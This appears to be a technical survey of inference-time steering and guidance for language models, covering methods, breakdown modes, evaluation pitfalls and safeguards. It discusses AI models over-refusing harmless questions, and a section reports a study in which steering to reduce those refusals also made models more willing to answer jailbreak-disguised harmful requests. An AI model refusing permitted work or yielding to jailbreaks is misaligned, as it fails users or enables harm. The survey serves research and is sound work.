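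The effect of guidance varies widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. Across all the constraints, 62% of prompts did clearly better with guidance at some strength, 23% succeeded without it, 9% did worse with it, and 4% almost never succeeded. The shares were nearly the same for Dream-7B, a second masked model. A falling average can mean that guidance has started to worsen results on some prompts while it still improves them on others.

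### Switching guidance off partway

Zhou and colleagues also tested how long guidance needs to stay on. For each prompt, they guided the model at α = 2 up to each of seven points between 5% and 60% of the way through generation. From each point, they let the model finish the text 24 times with guidance and 24 times without. They considered guidance unnecessary after a given point if, at that point and every later one, at least 90% of the unguided endings succeeded and the success rate of the guided endings was no more than 10 percentage points higher.

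When a prompt had such a point, the median was 16% to 42% of the way through generation, depending on the constraint, and more than half of the text was typically still blank. In new answers to 905 of these prompts, switching guidance off at the recorded point hardly changed the success rate (82% instead of 83%) and lowered perplexity from 123 to 85. The average number of model runs fell from 128 to 84, because unguided passes need only one run each.

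Switching guidance off partway through generation lowered the success rate by less than 3 percentage points on each of the 13 constraints, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. This result includes prompts with no safe switching point, which kept guidance to the end and so counted as no loss. They made up 4% to 49% of the prompts for 12 of the constraints and every prompt for the thirteenth, so the comparison doesn't test switching on that constraint. Among the prompts that did switch, the data could not rule out a loss of more than 3 points on five of the 12 constraints, but they did rule out a loss of more than 5.

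The switching point hardly moved once α was 1.5 or more, but weaker guidance had to stay on longer. For the length constraint, the median switching point was 60% of the way through generation at α = 0.5 and 15% at α = 2 or above. Lowering the strength may sometimes be simpler than switching guidance off early. Constant guidance at α = 0.5 met the length constraint 88% of the time, compared with 84% for guidance at α = 2 with an early switch-off. But with ten keywords, the early switch-off did better, at 75% against 64%.

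Zhou and colleagues explain these effects with the covariance rule given earlier for the average of any quality f. If f is the chance that an unguided model would finish the text successfully from the next state, a small amount of guidance helps only when the contrast favours states with a higher chance. It cannot help once every likely next state has the same chance. The rule is exact for a single small step, but it doesn't fully explain the gains. When they applied guidance only at the steps where they detected such a benefit, they didn't get the full improvement on most of the prompts that needed guidance.

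Rojas and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that strong guidance harms quality early and improves it later. But they study sample quality, while Zhou and colleagues measure whether an answer meets a constraint, which the model may settle before it has written most of the words. The experiments on LLaDA also tested stopping guidance early rather than starting it late. Stopping it early raised success on the sentiment constraint from 67% to 71%, which is one reason to doubt that late guidance always helps.

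### Why a continuous model tolerated larger scales

Guidance doesn't need a prompt. *Autoguidance* steers a model away from a weaker copy of itself, in the hope of exaggerating whatever makes the stronger model better. Applied to logits, this is the same calculation as DExperts without an expert, with the weaker copy as the anti-expert.

Lee and colleagues tried autoguidance on a continuous model with 179 million parameters and on two *discrete* models, which work with tokens throughout. The discrete models were MDLM, a masked model that starts from blanks, and Duo, which starts from random tokens. They made each weak copy by randomly switching off a tenth of the model's internal signals, a technique called *dropout*. The models wrote passages of 128 tokens in 128 to 1,024 passes, at guidance scales (γ) from 1 to 100.

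Both discrete models failed at scales of 10 or more, with perplexities above 1,750, while the continuous model stayed stable up to a scale of 100. At 1,024 passes, the continuous model's perplexity fell from 97 without guidance to 52 at γ = 50. The entropy of its word choices, a check on repetition, also fell from 4.29 to 4.00, compared with 4.31 for real text, so some of the gain came with a loss of variety.

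Lee and colleagues suggest that the discrete models fail because they predict tokens separately. Guidance multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities, which would amplify errors such as "new diego". They do not test this hypothesis directly.

Some evidence goes against the idea that separate predictions for blanks filled in the same pass cause the damage. MDLM failed even with 1,024 passes for 128 tokens, when a masked model should rarely fill two blanks at once. Guidance may have made it fill the blanks too quickly, as Rojas and colleagues' analysis would predict for some implementations. But LLaDA filled one blank per pass, so separate predictions can't explain why its perplexity still rose severalfold by α = 4.

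The difference between the two formulas may matter more. Suppose the better model gives "good" a probability of 0.80 and "Oscar-winning" 0.02, while the weak copy gives them 0.60 and 0.001. Guidance on logits favors the word with the larger ratio between the two models' probabilities, and at γ = 3 "Oscar-winning" is already more than five times as likely as "good". A continuous model adds a multiple of the difference in probability, which is 0.20 for "good" and only 0.019 for "Oscar-winning", so "good" stays at least ten times as far above zero at any guidance scale. This calculation covers only a single pass, and the explanation is also untested.

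It also means that γ = 10 is a much stronger intervention in a discrete model than in a continuous one. It would be fairer to compare the models' perplexities at the same entropy.

Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, steer the hidden states of two masked models, LLaDA and MDLM, towards those of a reference text, such as a cheerful review. On each pass they blank out part of the reference to match the unfinished text, average the hidden states of neighbouring tokens in both, and add α times the difference. Averaging is meant to keep the general tone and lose the exact wording. This contrast shrinks as the two texts become more alike, so the steering weakens. At similar computing cost, the method scored 10 to 60 percentage points higher than the alternatives on whether the text had the desired attribute.

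### Which weak copy gives a useful contrast

Developers of image models usually take the weak copy for autoguidance from an earlier stage of training. In *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that for language models the copy must come from a much earlier stage than is usual for image models. They trained two continuous models from scratch, FLM (a design from Lee and colleagues) and ELF, which works with compressed representations of text. At first both models repeated the same phrases, so their text had low entropy and misleadingly low perplexity. Entropy then rose steeply, after which the writing gradually improved.

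Only copies saved before the climb were useful for guidance. Every later copy made the guided text collapse, even though the later copies produced better text on their own and behaved more like the finished model. Dilip and colleagues conclude that guidance helps by steering the model away from repetition. If so, a useful weak copy needs a specific fault that the finished model still has to a lesser degree. A later copy has mostly lost that fault, and its remaining differences from the finished model may have little to do with quality. The pattern is more convincing because it appeared in two different designs, but both models were small, and the researchers did not isolate repetition as the cause.

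This finding led to a method that avoids running a second full model, which doubles the computation. Dilip and colleagues attached a small network, a *probe*, to the finished model's hidden states and trained it to predict the text from them. The probe's poorer predictions replace those of the weak copy, and the probe needs about 2% as much computation as the model. Probes worked best on early layers. Later layers already contain most of the model's final answer, so a probe there predicts nearly the same thing as the model, leaving almost no contrast.

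A model's weakness is not enough to make it a good guide. A separate one-layer model could hardly guide ELF, while a probe on ELF's own first layer worked well. The probe shares ELF's internal states, so its mistakes are probably more closely related to the ones that guidance needs to correct.

To avoid rewarding repetition, Dilip and colleagues compared perplexities at the same entropy, 5.40, roughly that of the training text. Probe guidance lowered perplexity from 38 to 23 for the largest ELF model and from 79 to 65 for FLM, where it also beat the dropout method. In a larger continuous model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions rose by 16.8 percentage points, but the researchers had also changed how the model scores its answers.

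The guided text is still far from good. One sample from the largest ELF model, with a perplexity of 25, describes the taxes of "more wealthy low-income families".

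## Recognising breakdown, and what the measures miss

Steered text can make no sense and still have low perplexity, as the sample about low-income families did. Other failures are obvious from perplexity but score well on a different measure, so it helps to separate the kinds of failure before choosing how to measure them.

In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *attribute collapse* for a rapid loss of fluency once steering strength passes a critical value. They found it in both GeDi and DExperts, and blamed it on an imbalance between words that carry the attribute and words that hold a sentence together. In their example, after "The painting", a positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "of" 0.03, while a negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. At these probabilities, each unit of α in DExperts would multiply the odds of "good" over "of" by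 about 17, even though "The painting good" is ungrammatical.

### Six ways for text to fail

Zhong and colleagues collected the examples of strange words and repetition below from GeDi and DExperts. The other examples are invented.

| Failure | Example | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Strange or off-topic words | "Once upon a time Screenshot worse" | Perplexity rises sharply |
| Pull towards the training data | A recipe with "a strong supporting cast of vegetables" | Film vocabulary in answers to unrelated prompts |
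| Repetition | "waste of my time waste of your time" | Fewer distinct phrases within each text |
| Loss of variety | Every story about a dog opens with "What a wonderful dog" | Fewer distinct phrases across many answers to one prompt |
| Loss of unrelated ability | "Great question! 17 times 6 is 112." | Lower scores on a test unrelated to the attribute |
| The attribute without an answer | "Sorry, I can't help with that", after a harmless question | Readers rate the text as irrelevant to the prompt |

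Some signs of breakdown are easy to miss. Sentiment experiments often use openings such as "The movie" or "The book", so a drift towards film reviews looks like success. Variety can also shrink while other measures stay steady. When Zhong and colleagues raised the strength of their own method from 10 to 140 (on a scale unrelated to α), perplexity remained stable, but the share of distinct three-token phrases fell from 0.844 to 0.785.

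### Why one score is not enough

Zhong and colleagues steered GPT-2 Medium towards positive or negative sentiment, generating 50 tokens at a time. For DExperts they used α = 2.4 and sampled from the 200 most likely tokens instead of using nucleus sampling. A classifier scored all the text, and three people rated 100 samples from each method on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | Right sentiment, classifier (%) | Sentiment, readers | Perplexity | Fluency, readers | Dist-3 |
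|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.1 | 2.54 | 34.9 | 3.56 | 0.77 |
| GeDi | 94.2 | 3.38 | 169.9 | 2.60 | 0.74 |
| DExperts | 94.7 | 3.51 | 52.0 | 3.02 | 0.85 |

The classifier flagged almost no problems in DExperts' output, but readers gave it middling ratings for sentiment and fluency. DExperts also had the highest variety score of the three, probably in part because strange words count as new ones.

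Perplexity has the opposite weakness, since a loop is easy to predict and therefore scores well. Suppose a text starts with a five-token phrase, to which the reference model assigns a probability of 1% per token, and then repeats the phrase for another 45 tokens, to which the model assigns 90% each. The text's perplexity is 1.7, far lower than that of good human writing.

Good writing can also score badly because it is unfamiliar to the model. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues measured GPT-2 Medium's perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English and on their equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English. People wrote both sets, and the model was not steered, yet its perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets.

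Perplexity also depends on the reference model. Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same unsteered text twice, first with a larger model from the same family as the one that wrote it and then with Qwen3-14B. The perplexity of Gemma's text rose from 3.36 to 5.31, while that of a smaller Qwen model's text fell from 4.28 to 4.09. Llama looked more fluent than Qwen with the same-family references but less fluent with Qwen3-14B. They prefer same-family references, which is sensible, but a different model then scores each family, so perplexities are safest to compare within a single base model.

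An average hides how the damage is distributed. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has a perplexity of 1,000, the mean is about 30, the same as if every text had become slightly worse. Some researchers average the log-probabilities first, which gives 20.8, so the ruined text barely affects the result. Coroi's classifier-steered answers had this problem.

Attribute classifiers also have weaknesses, starting with their sensitivity to vocabulary. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAI, a method that steers with word counts alone. To make text easier to read, SWAI gives higher scores to tokens that are more common in elementary news articles than in harder ones. At each step, it adds 1.5 to the logits of the better-scoring half of the 100 most likely tokens. The scores ignore context, yet GPT-4o judged 84.5% of the resulting texts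 to be at the intended one of three reading levels. On a small sample, three human readers agreed about 71% of the time. Much of this success may be genuine, since reading level is partly a matter of vocabulary, but a method can evidently satisfy an automatic judge by choosing the right words.

Toxicity scores become less reliable as steering succeeds. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained. A steady rate of false flags could explain much of this. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 135, of which 90 are toxic. If steering leaves only 10 toxic texts, it flags about 59, of which only 9 are toxic. The number of toxic texts has fallen by 90%, but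 the number of flags has fallen by little more than half.

Many of the false alarms are on text by or about minorities. Xu and colleagues say this is because annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and because real abuse often names the group it attacks. A steering method trained on the resulting labels learns to avoid both the dialect and mentions of minority groups, and a classifier trained on similar labels gives it a better score for avoiding them. When Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's strength, its perplexity on tweets in African American English rose from three times to almost 400 times its perplexity on the other tweets.

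Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare steered continuations with plain GPT-2's. Workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often after prompts in African American English. One such prompt described confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, and GeDi continued with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u", which is harmless but useless. Part of the general loss of quality came from training on online comments and testing on tweets. Xu and colleagues didn't test DExperts, but its expert and anti-expert were trained on comments labelled in much the same way, so it probably has some of the same bias.

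### Designing a sound test

A test of steering should start at zero strength and continue until the text clearly breaks down, because a curve that stops earlier can't show how much further the strength could be raised. Saglam and Kalogerias did this with RAD, which scores possible continuations with a separate reward model and controls steering strength with a setting called β. On GPT-2 Large, raising β from 0 to 100 lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.591 to 0.134, while perplexity rose from 4.1 to 7.2. Raising it from 300 to 500 lowered toxicity only from 0.070 to 0.062, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 35.8, so someone who saw only the toxicity scores would choose the highest setting.

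Attribute scores can also rise and then fall as strength increases. In An and colleagues' work, 64.7% of texts were at the right reading level with a bonus of 1.0 and 84.5% with 1.5, but the share declined at 2.0 and 2.5. Finding a peak like this requires testing strengths at small enough intervals.

The results are easiest to judge on a plot of attribute score against text quality, with one point for each steering strength. Two methods can then be compared at equal quality, even though their strengths are on different scales. Both should use the same base model, temperature and limits on token choice. The classifier that scores the text should be different from the one that steers it, and ideally trained on different data.

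Perplexity and attribute scores don't measure ability, so the test also needs a task unrelated to the attribute. Arithmetic is a good choice because strong guidance lowered accuracy on word problems even when the answers kept the right format. Test outputs should also be as long as those in real use, whereas most toxicity experiments generate only 20 tokens.

Human raters should score the target attribute, fluency and relevance to the prompt separately, without knowing which text is steered. They should also read the worst outputs, not just typical ones. If 1% of outputs are ruined, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

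### Toxicity against fluency

Saglam and Kalogerias compared several kinds of detoxification in the experiment where DExperts did poorly. The table shows their results for GPT-2 Large. Toxification Reversal and DeStein steer hidden states. TIDE, their own method, repeatedly adjusts the prompt's *embeddings*, the numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, until the continuation's toxicity score drops below 0.5.

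| Method | What it changes | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | nothing | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | token scores | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | token scores | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | token scores | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | token scores | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
| Toxification Reversal | hidden states | 0.334 | 0.321 | 6.63 |
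| DeStein | hidden states | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | prompt embeddings | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

Where a method intervenes doesn't predict how well it performs. RAD at β = 50 beat Toxification Reversal on both toxicity and perplexity, and at β = 100 it beat GeDi on both, even though both methods change token scores. DeStein had the lowest average maximum toxicity in the table and the highest perplexity. RAD has no setting near that perplexity, so we can't say whether RAD or DeStein is better.

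TIDE uses the Perspective classifier as it runs, and Perspective also supplies the toxicity scores on which TIDE looks best. Its toxicity probability of 0.003 mostly reflects its stopping rule. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the text with a different classifier, TIDE's lead over RAD at similar perplexity shrank from 0.053 to 0.007 on GPT-2. On Qwen3-4B the lead was large under both classifiers, so TIDE does have an advantage on some models.

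The comparison is least fair to DExperts, because the low temperature probably weakened its contrast. A second experiment supports this explanation. At a temperature of 0.1, another logit method, SASA, reduced toxicity probability only from 0.639 to 0.621. At a temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt, the same setting reduced it from 0.991 to 0.443. Saglam and Kalogerias didn't run DExperts at the higher temperature, and they collected no human ratings.

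### Does steering spare other behaviour?

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used activation steering to reduce these refusals and checked what else changed. They tested five methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, choosing strengths that increased answers to harmless questions while preserving refusals of harmful ones. They then combined 100 harmful requests with 25 *jailbreaks*, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training.

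The table shows results for the method that adds the average difference between the hidden states for wanted and unwanted responses. Each cell gives the score before and after steering. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Suspicious but harmless questions answered | General knowledge | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
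|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Goyal and Daumé steered models towards answering harmless questions. This worked, and it looked fairly safe on ordinary harmful requests. But with jailbreaks, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, even though the steering examples included refusals of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks make the hidden states of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones, so the steering also makes the model more willing to answer disguised harmful requests.

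General knowledge and fluency mostly held up. The clearest exception was a method that learns its steering vector directly from example answers. It cut Qwen's general knowledge score from 0.62 to 0.33 and raised its perplexity from 3.8 to 16.0. Goyal and Daumé measured perplexity on neutral questions because a stock refusal is so predictable that it would score as fluent.

A second experiment steered models to rely on a supplied passage over their own memory. This worked when the passage was relevant, and accuracy usually changed little when there was no passage. But when the passage was distracting, such as one about the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994, steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

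Goyal and Daumé didn't test logit contrasts, so their results don't show whether DExperts or guidance would weaken safety in the same way. Logit contrasts can affect refusals, however, since chatbots steered with them have refused legitimate questions along with off-topic ones. A developer who uses them to reduce refusals should therefore test with jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests.

### Logit contrasts against prompting and activation steering

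An and colleagues compared DExperts with prompting on two Llama models. With the 8B model, DExperts produced the requested level of politeness 68.8% of the time, against 56.7% for prompting, and had slightly lower perplexity. It also did better at producing toxic or non-toxic text on request (76.9% against 50.3%). But on reading level it scored 35.1%, about the same as guessing among three levels. The detailed scores are consistent with the judge having put every DExperts text at the same level, so the method had no visible control over reading level.

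These results are weak evidence about chat models, because An and colleagues used models without instruction tuning, which often follow prompts poorly. Chat models are a fairer test of prompting. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a contrast mostly gave small gains over plain prompting on formatting. It made the largest difference when the model was prompted to do something its training discouraged, such as playing a weak student.

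Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report in *Steer Like the LLM* that activation steering often does worse than prompting. They found that a prompt strongly affects how a model processes some tokens and barely affects others, a pattern that popular activation methods fail to reproduce. Their method estimates a separate steering strength for each token. It outperformed existing activation methods on three benchmarks, especially when the text had to be coherent, and compared well with prompting on two.

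A contrast between two prompts varies from token to token automatically, because it is close to zero wherever the prompts lead to the same predictions. It therefore plausibly causes fewer unwanted side effects than a vector added with the same strength at every token. The experiment on proteins, where steering by logits worked better than activation steering, is consistent with this, but there is little direct evidence from ordinary text. A better prompt is easy to try, whereas a contrast requires the model's logits and at least one extra pass per token, so it makes sense to use a contrast only when careful prompting has failed.

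## Ways to keep strong steering from breaking the text

When careful prompting has failed and a task needs a strong contrast, developers can limit which tokens the contrast can promote, which is the safeguard that takes the least compute. They can also vary the strength from token to token, steer only some of the tokens, or generate several texts at once and favour the better ones. Each safeguard deals with a different failure, so a method that runs at high strength may need more than one.

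### Restricting the choice of words

Liu and colleagues keep DExperts within the base model's nucleus by setting every other token's logit to minus infinity, which no finite contrast can undo. In the film example, this excludes "Oscar-winning" and gives "good" a probability of 0.99 at α = 3, compared with 0.33 without the restriction. The KL divergence from the base model stays below 0.7 at any strength, while without the restriction it reaches 6.4 by α = 4.

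It matters whether the nucleus is applied before or after steering. Text generators usually apply it last, just before sampling. In the film example at α = 4, "Oscar-winning" would by then have 95% of the probability. It alone would fill a nucleus of 0.9, so the restriction would remove "good".

The restriction needs almost no extra computation, because DExperts calculates the base model's predictions anyway. But it prevents steering from introducing a word to which the base model gives a low probability. If the base model gives "awful" a probability of 95%, a nucleus of 0.9 contains only that word, so it will be chosen however strong the steering is. This may be one reason DExperts made only 36% of continuations positive after negative prompts. A nucleus would probably also have blocked the four hash marks that proxy-tuning added to arithmetic answers.

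*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured how much it can help to restrict which tokens are eligible. The method compares a large model with a small one from the same family and picks tokens by the contrast alone, which steering approaches at very high strength. The eligible tokens are those whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth that of its most likely token.

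In one passage where "1961" was a good continuation, the token with the highest contrast was "NetMessage". The large model gave it a probability of 3 in a billion, but the small model's probability was almost 40,000 times lower. When Li and colleagues removed the threshold, perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000, and a 0-to-1 score for resemblance to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01. The variety score rose to its maximum of 1.0 because random words rarely repeat.

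The threshold also protects words that both models consider very likely. GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%. The contrast for "orn" is therefore close to zero, and many bad continuations would score higher, but the threshold leaves "orn" as the only candidate.

With the threshold in place, human raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency, on continuations of 256 tokens. Extreme strength therefore doesn't have to ruin a text. But this contrast is unusually safe because large models write more coherently than small ones, so it rewards good writing directly, unlike a contrast between positive and negative reviews. The choice of weak model also mattered, as the resemblance score was only 0.73 with a weak model that used just the previous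 two words as context.

Mu and colleagues found that the same one-tenth rule helped only modestly with guidance, possibly because the contrast between two prompts, at scales up to 2, was rarely large enough to make an implausible token the most likely one.

The two restrictions usually agree, but they differ when the base model puts most of its probability on one word or spreads it evenly over many. Suppose the top three words have probabilities of 85%, 6% and 4%. A nucleus of 0.9 keeps the first two, while the one-tenth rule keeps only the first. If 100 words are equally likely, the one-tenth rule keeps them all, while the nucleus drops ten that are as likely as the rest.

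Neither restriction can prevent drift, because each checks one token at a time. In an unsteered example from Li and colleagues, GPT-2 XL continued an article about a Sonic the Hedgehog video game, using nucleus sampling at 0.95. The text turned into an email and then into a message to a singer, even though every token was plausible after the ones before it.

Steering can make drift more likely by pushing in the same direction at every step. Suppose it raises the chance that a sentence mentions films from 2% to 5%. Over 20 sentences, the chance of at least one mention rises from 33% to 64%. Once films have come up, the base model itself assigns film vocabulary a higher probability, so the nucleus, which depends on the text so far, includes more of it.

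### Setting the strength at each token

A single strength for the whole text is too high at some tokens and too low at others. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in context-aware decoding, the form of guidance that leaves a source document out of the second pass. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) report that this method raised the factuality of LLaMA's summaries by 14.3% and helped particularly when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training.

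*AdaCAD* (2024) replaces the fixed strength with a measure of how much the two predictions disagree. If P is the prediction without the document and Q the prediction with it, the strength at each token is

αₜ = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

This quantity, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, is zero when P and Q are identical. It is largest when they share no tokens, at 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base-2 logarithms. Calculating it adds little work, since context-aware decoding already runs the model twice.

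Two predictions can agree about every likely word and still differ enormously about rare ones. A fixed strength amplifies those differences, so it doesn't reliably adapt by itself, even though the contrast is zero wherever the predictions agree. The divergence weights each token by its probability, so rare tokens hardly affect it. In the film example, "Oscar-winning" has the largest contrast, 3.0, but adds only about 0.005 to the divergence between expert and anti-expert.

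The rule also weakens steering more when P and Q disagree slightly than when they disagree strongly. When P and Q are close, the divergence is about one eighth of the variance of the contrast, so halving every contrast divides the strength by four and the amount added to each logit by eight.

The rule is safe partly because it steers very little. In the film example, it would set a strength of 0.10 and raise the probability of "good" only from 50% to 54%. It could never reach the strength of 2.0 that DExperts used for toxicity. A developer could multiply the divergence by a constant, but a factor of 20 would bring the strength in this example back to 2, where "Oscar-winning" becomes a problem again unless a nucleus excludes it.

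Disagreement between predictions also doesn't show which one is right. A misleading document can cause as much disagreement as a useful one, so an adaptive rule could worsen the kind of loss that Goyal and Daumé found with distracting passages.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes CoCoA, which uses more information. It combines the change in entropy when the document is added with a different divergence, one that responds more to rare tokens. It then checks whether one token is clearly the most likely when the document is included. This could help when a document creates confusion without supporting any particular answer, but a document that strongly supports a wrong answer would still pass the last check.

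Experiments on images suggest another weakness of adaptive strength. In *SoftCFG*, Xu, Blaschko and Tiulpin (2025) found that in some models that generate an image token by token, the difference between guided and unguided predictions fades quickly as generation moves further from the prompt. A rule based on that difference would then reduce the strength just as the prompt was losing its influence. If the same happens in long texts, an adaptive strength could prevent breakdown early on but let the text drift from the prompt later.

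### Steering only some tokens

Steering can also skip tokens or become much weaker where the text doesn't need it. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers only where the model is uncertain. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) chooses positions at random. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) scales the strength to how much the text resembles what the steering is meant to avoid.

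| Method | What it changes | Where it steers | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Inference-time Alignment | logits | where the base model is uncertain | a second model scores likely tokens at each steered step |
| Bernoulli sparse steering | hidden states | at randomly chosen positions | one vector addition at each steered position |
| DSAS | hidden states | mainly where the text resembles unwanted text | a small classifier at each steered layer |

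#### Where the model is uncertain

Sparse Inference-time Alignment doesn't use a contrast between two predictors. Hu and colleagues trained a second model, the *value model*, to estimate from a partial answer how good the finished answer will be. At each step, their method calculates the entropy H of the base model's prediction and applies

P_β(i) ∝ P(i) · exp(β · V(i)) if H is above a threshold, and P(i) otherwise

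V(i) is the estimated value after adding token i, and β is the strength. This is the same exponential rule as before, with V in place of the contrast. The idea is that a confident prediction often completes a word or a fixed phrase, where steering can damage the text but offers little benefit.

They tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Nearly all the models scored best when the method steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. When it steered every token, raising β didn't reliably help and sometimes made the answers much worse. Steering fewer tokens allowed a higher β and led to better scores.

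Which tokens were steered mattered as well as how many. Choosing tokens at random did consistently worse than choosing them by entropy. Steering only the start of an answer worked fairly well for safety, where the wording of the first few words often determines whether the model refuses, but less well for helpfulness.

The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 across models, equivalent to about 2.7 equally likely options if the entropy uses natural logarithms. The film example has an entropy of 1.04, so this method would steer there. High entropy shows that the model has a real choice, but it doesn't remove "Oscar-winning" from the options. Hu and colleagues also limited the choice to the ten most likely tokens, and a contrast applied in the same way would need a similar limit.

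Their scores come mainly from a reward model in the same series as the one used to train the value model. The two may share preferences that human readers don't have, though a check with GPT-4o showed the same trends. The researchers also acknowledge that their method never steers confident tokens, some of which have large effects later in the text.

#### At random

Eshraghi and colleagues steered hidden states with a vector associated with toxicity or with an emotion. At each position, they added the vector with probability p. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Steering 70% of them kept over 75% of the gain in fear and sadness.

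The results on Gemma 2 2B vary more between tasks. Toxicity fell by 0.237 with p = 0.5 and by 0.263 with p = 0.9, so the extra steering added little. Toxicity can't fall below zero, so full steering may have been stronger than necessary on that task. There was more room to improve on fear, and skipping tokens lost much of the effect. The probability of fear rose by only 0.108 with p = 0.5, compared with 0.251 with p = 0.9.

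Perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of steered tokens. But the researchers kept the size of the vector fixed in this comparison, so steering fewer tokens also meant less steering overall. Lowering the strength at every token might protect fluency just as well. The best vector size rose as p fell, which suggests that the two settings partly substitute for each other.

Choosing positions at random may work better for steering hidden states than for steering logits. After a hidden state is changed, later tokens can still draw on it through the model's cache, so the effect can carry across skipped positions. A change to the logits affects later text only through the token it selects. This might explain why Eshraghi and colleagues had more success with random positions than Hu and colleagues, although the two teams also used different tasks and measures.

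Some of the fluency came from other safeguards. The researchers rescaled each steered hidden state to its original length, capped its component in the steering direction, and penalised repeated tokens. In a test on Gemma, these measures together lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third. One sample with half its tokens steered towards fear still contained the phrase "that's something I going to tell me going to be okay", and the emotion classifier gave that sample a fear probability of 0.98.

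#### Where the text needs it

DSAS can adjust any method that changes hidden states. At each steered layer, a small classifier estimates how much the hidden state of a token resembles those from unwanted text. If h is this estimate, between 0 and 1, the method uses

new state = (1 − h) · original state + h · steered state

A token gets no steering when h is 0 and full steering when h is 1. The classifiers need only 32 examples of unwanted text and 32 control sentences, which represent text that steering should leave unchanged. They add very little computation.

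Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested DSAS on prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. The table compares a method that adds a constant vector, with and without DSAS. For each version, the researchers chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering a general knowledge score by more than 3%.

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered (%) | Toxicity, constant vector (%) | Toxicity, with DSAS (%) | Wikipedia perplexity (unsteered / constant / DSAS) |
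|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 13.7 / 14.3 / 14.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.8 / 15.5 / 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 10.7 / 11.1 / 11.0 |

Toxicity was lower on all three models, with no more harm to ordinary text. However, perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts existing Wikipedia sentences, not how fluent its own replies are. DSAS is mostly inactive on such sentences, so it should score well even if the replies it does steer are poor.

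In a harmless demonstration, the researchers steered Qwen away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale. Under constant steering, the model continued with programming instructions, while with DSAS it continued with an old man who had many children. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loved eating bananas, one DSAS sample continued with "He lives in the file", followed by what looks like a file name. That sample used twice the strength of the constant steering. DSAS protected the text that needed no steering, but a developer would still need another safeguard when steering is needed.

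### Correcting whole texts

All the safeguards so far act on one token at a time, so the gap between stepwise and whole-text steering remains. Sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several partial texts side by side, reduces this gap. In the earlier two-token example, it can raise the share of texts that begin with A from 50% towards the intended 62%.

Suppose the software starts ten texts by the stepwise rule, five with A and five with B. At the second token, it multiplies each text's weight by the normaliser for that step, which is 1.64 after A and 1 after B. The texts starting with A then have a total weight of 8.2 out of 13.2, or 62%. The software draws ten texts from this set in proportion to weight, copying some and dropping others, and continues from there.

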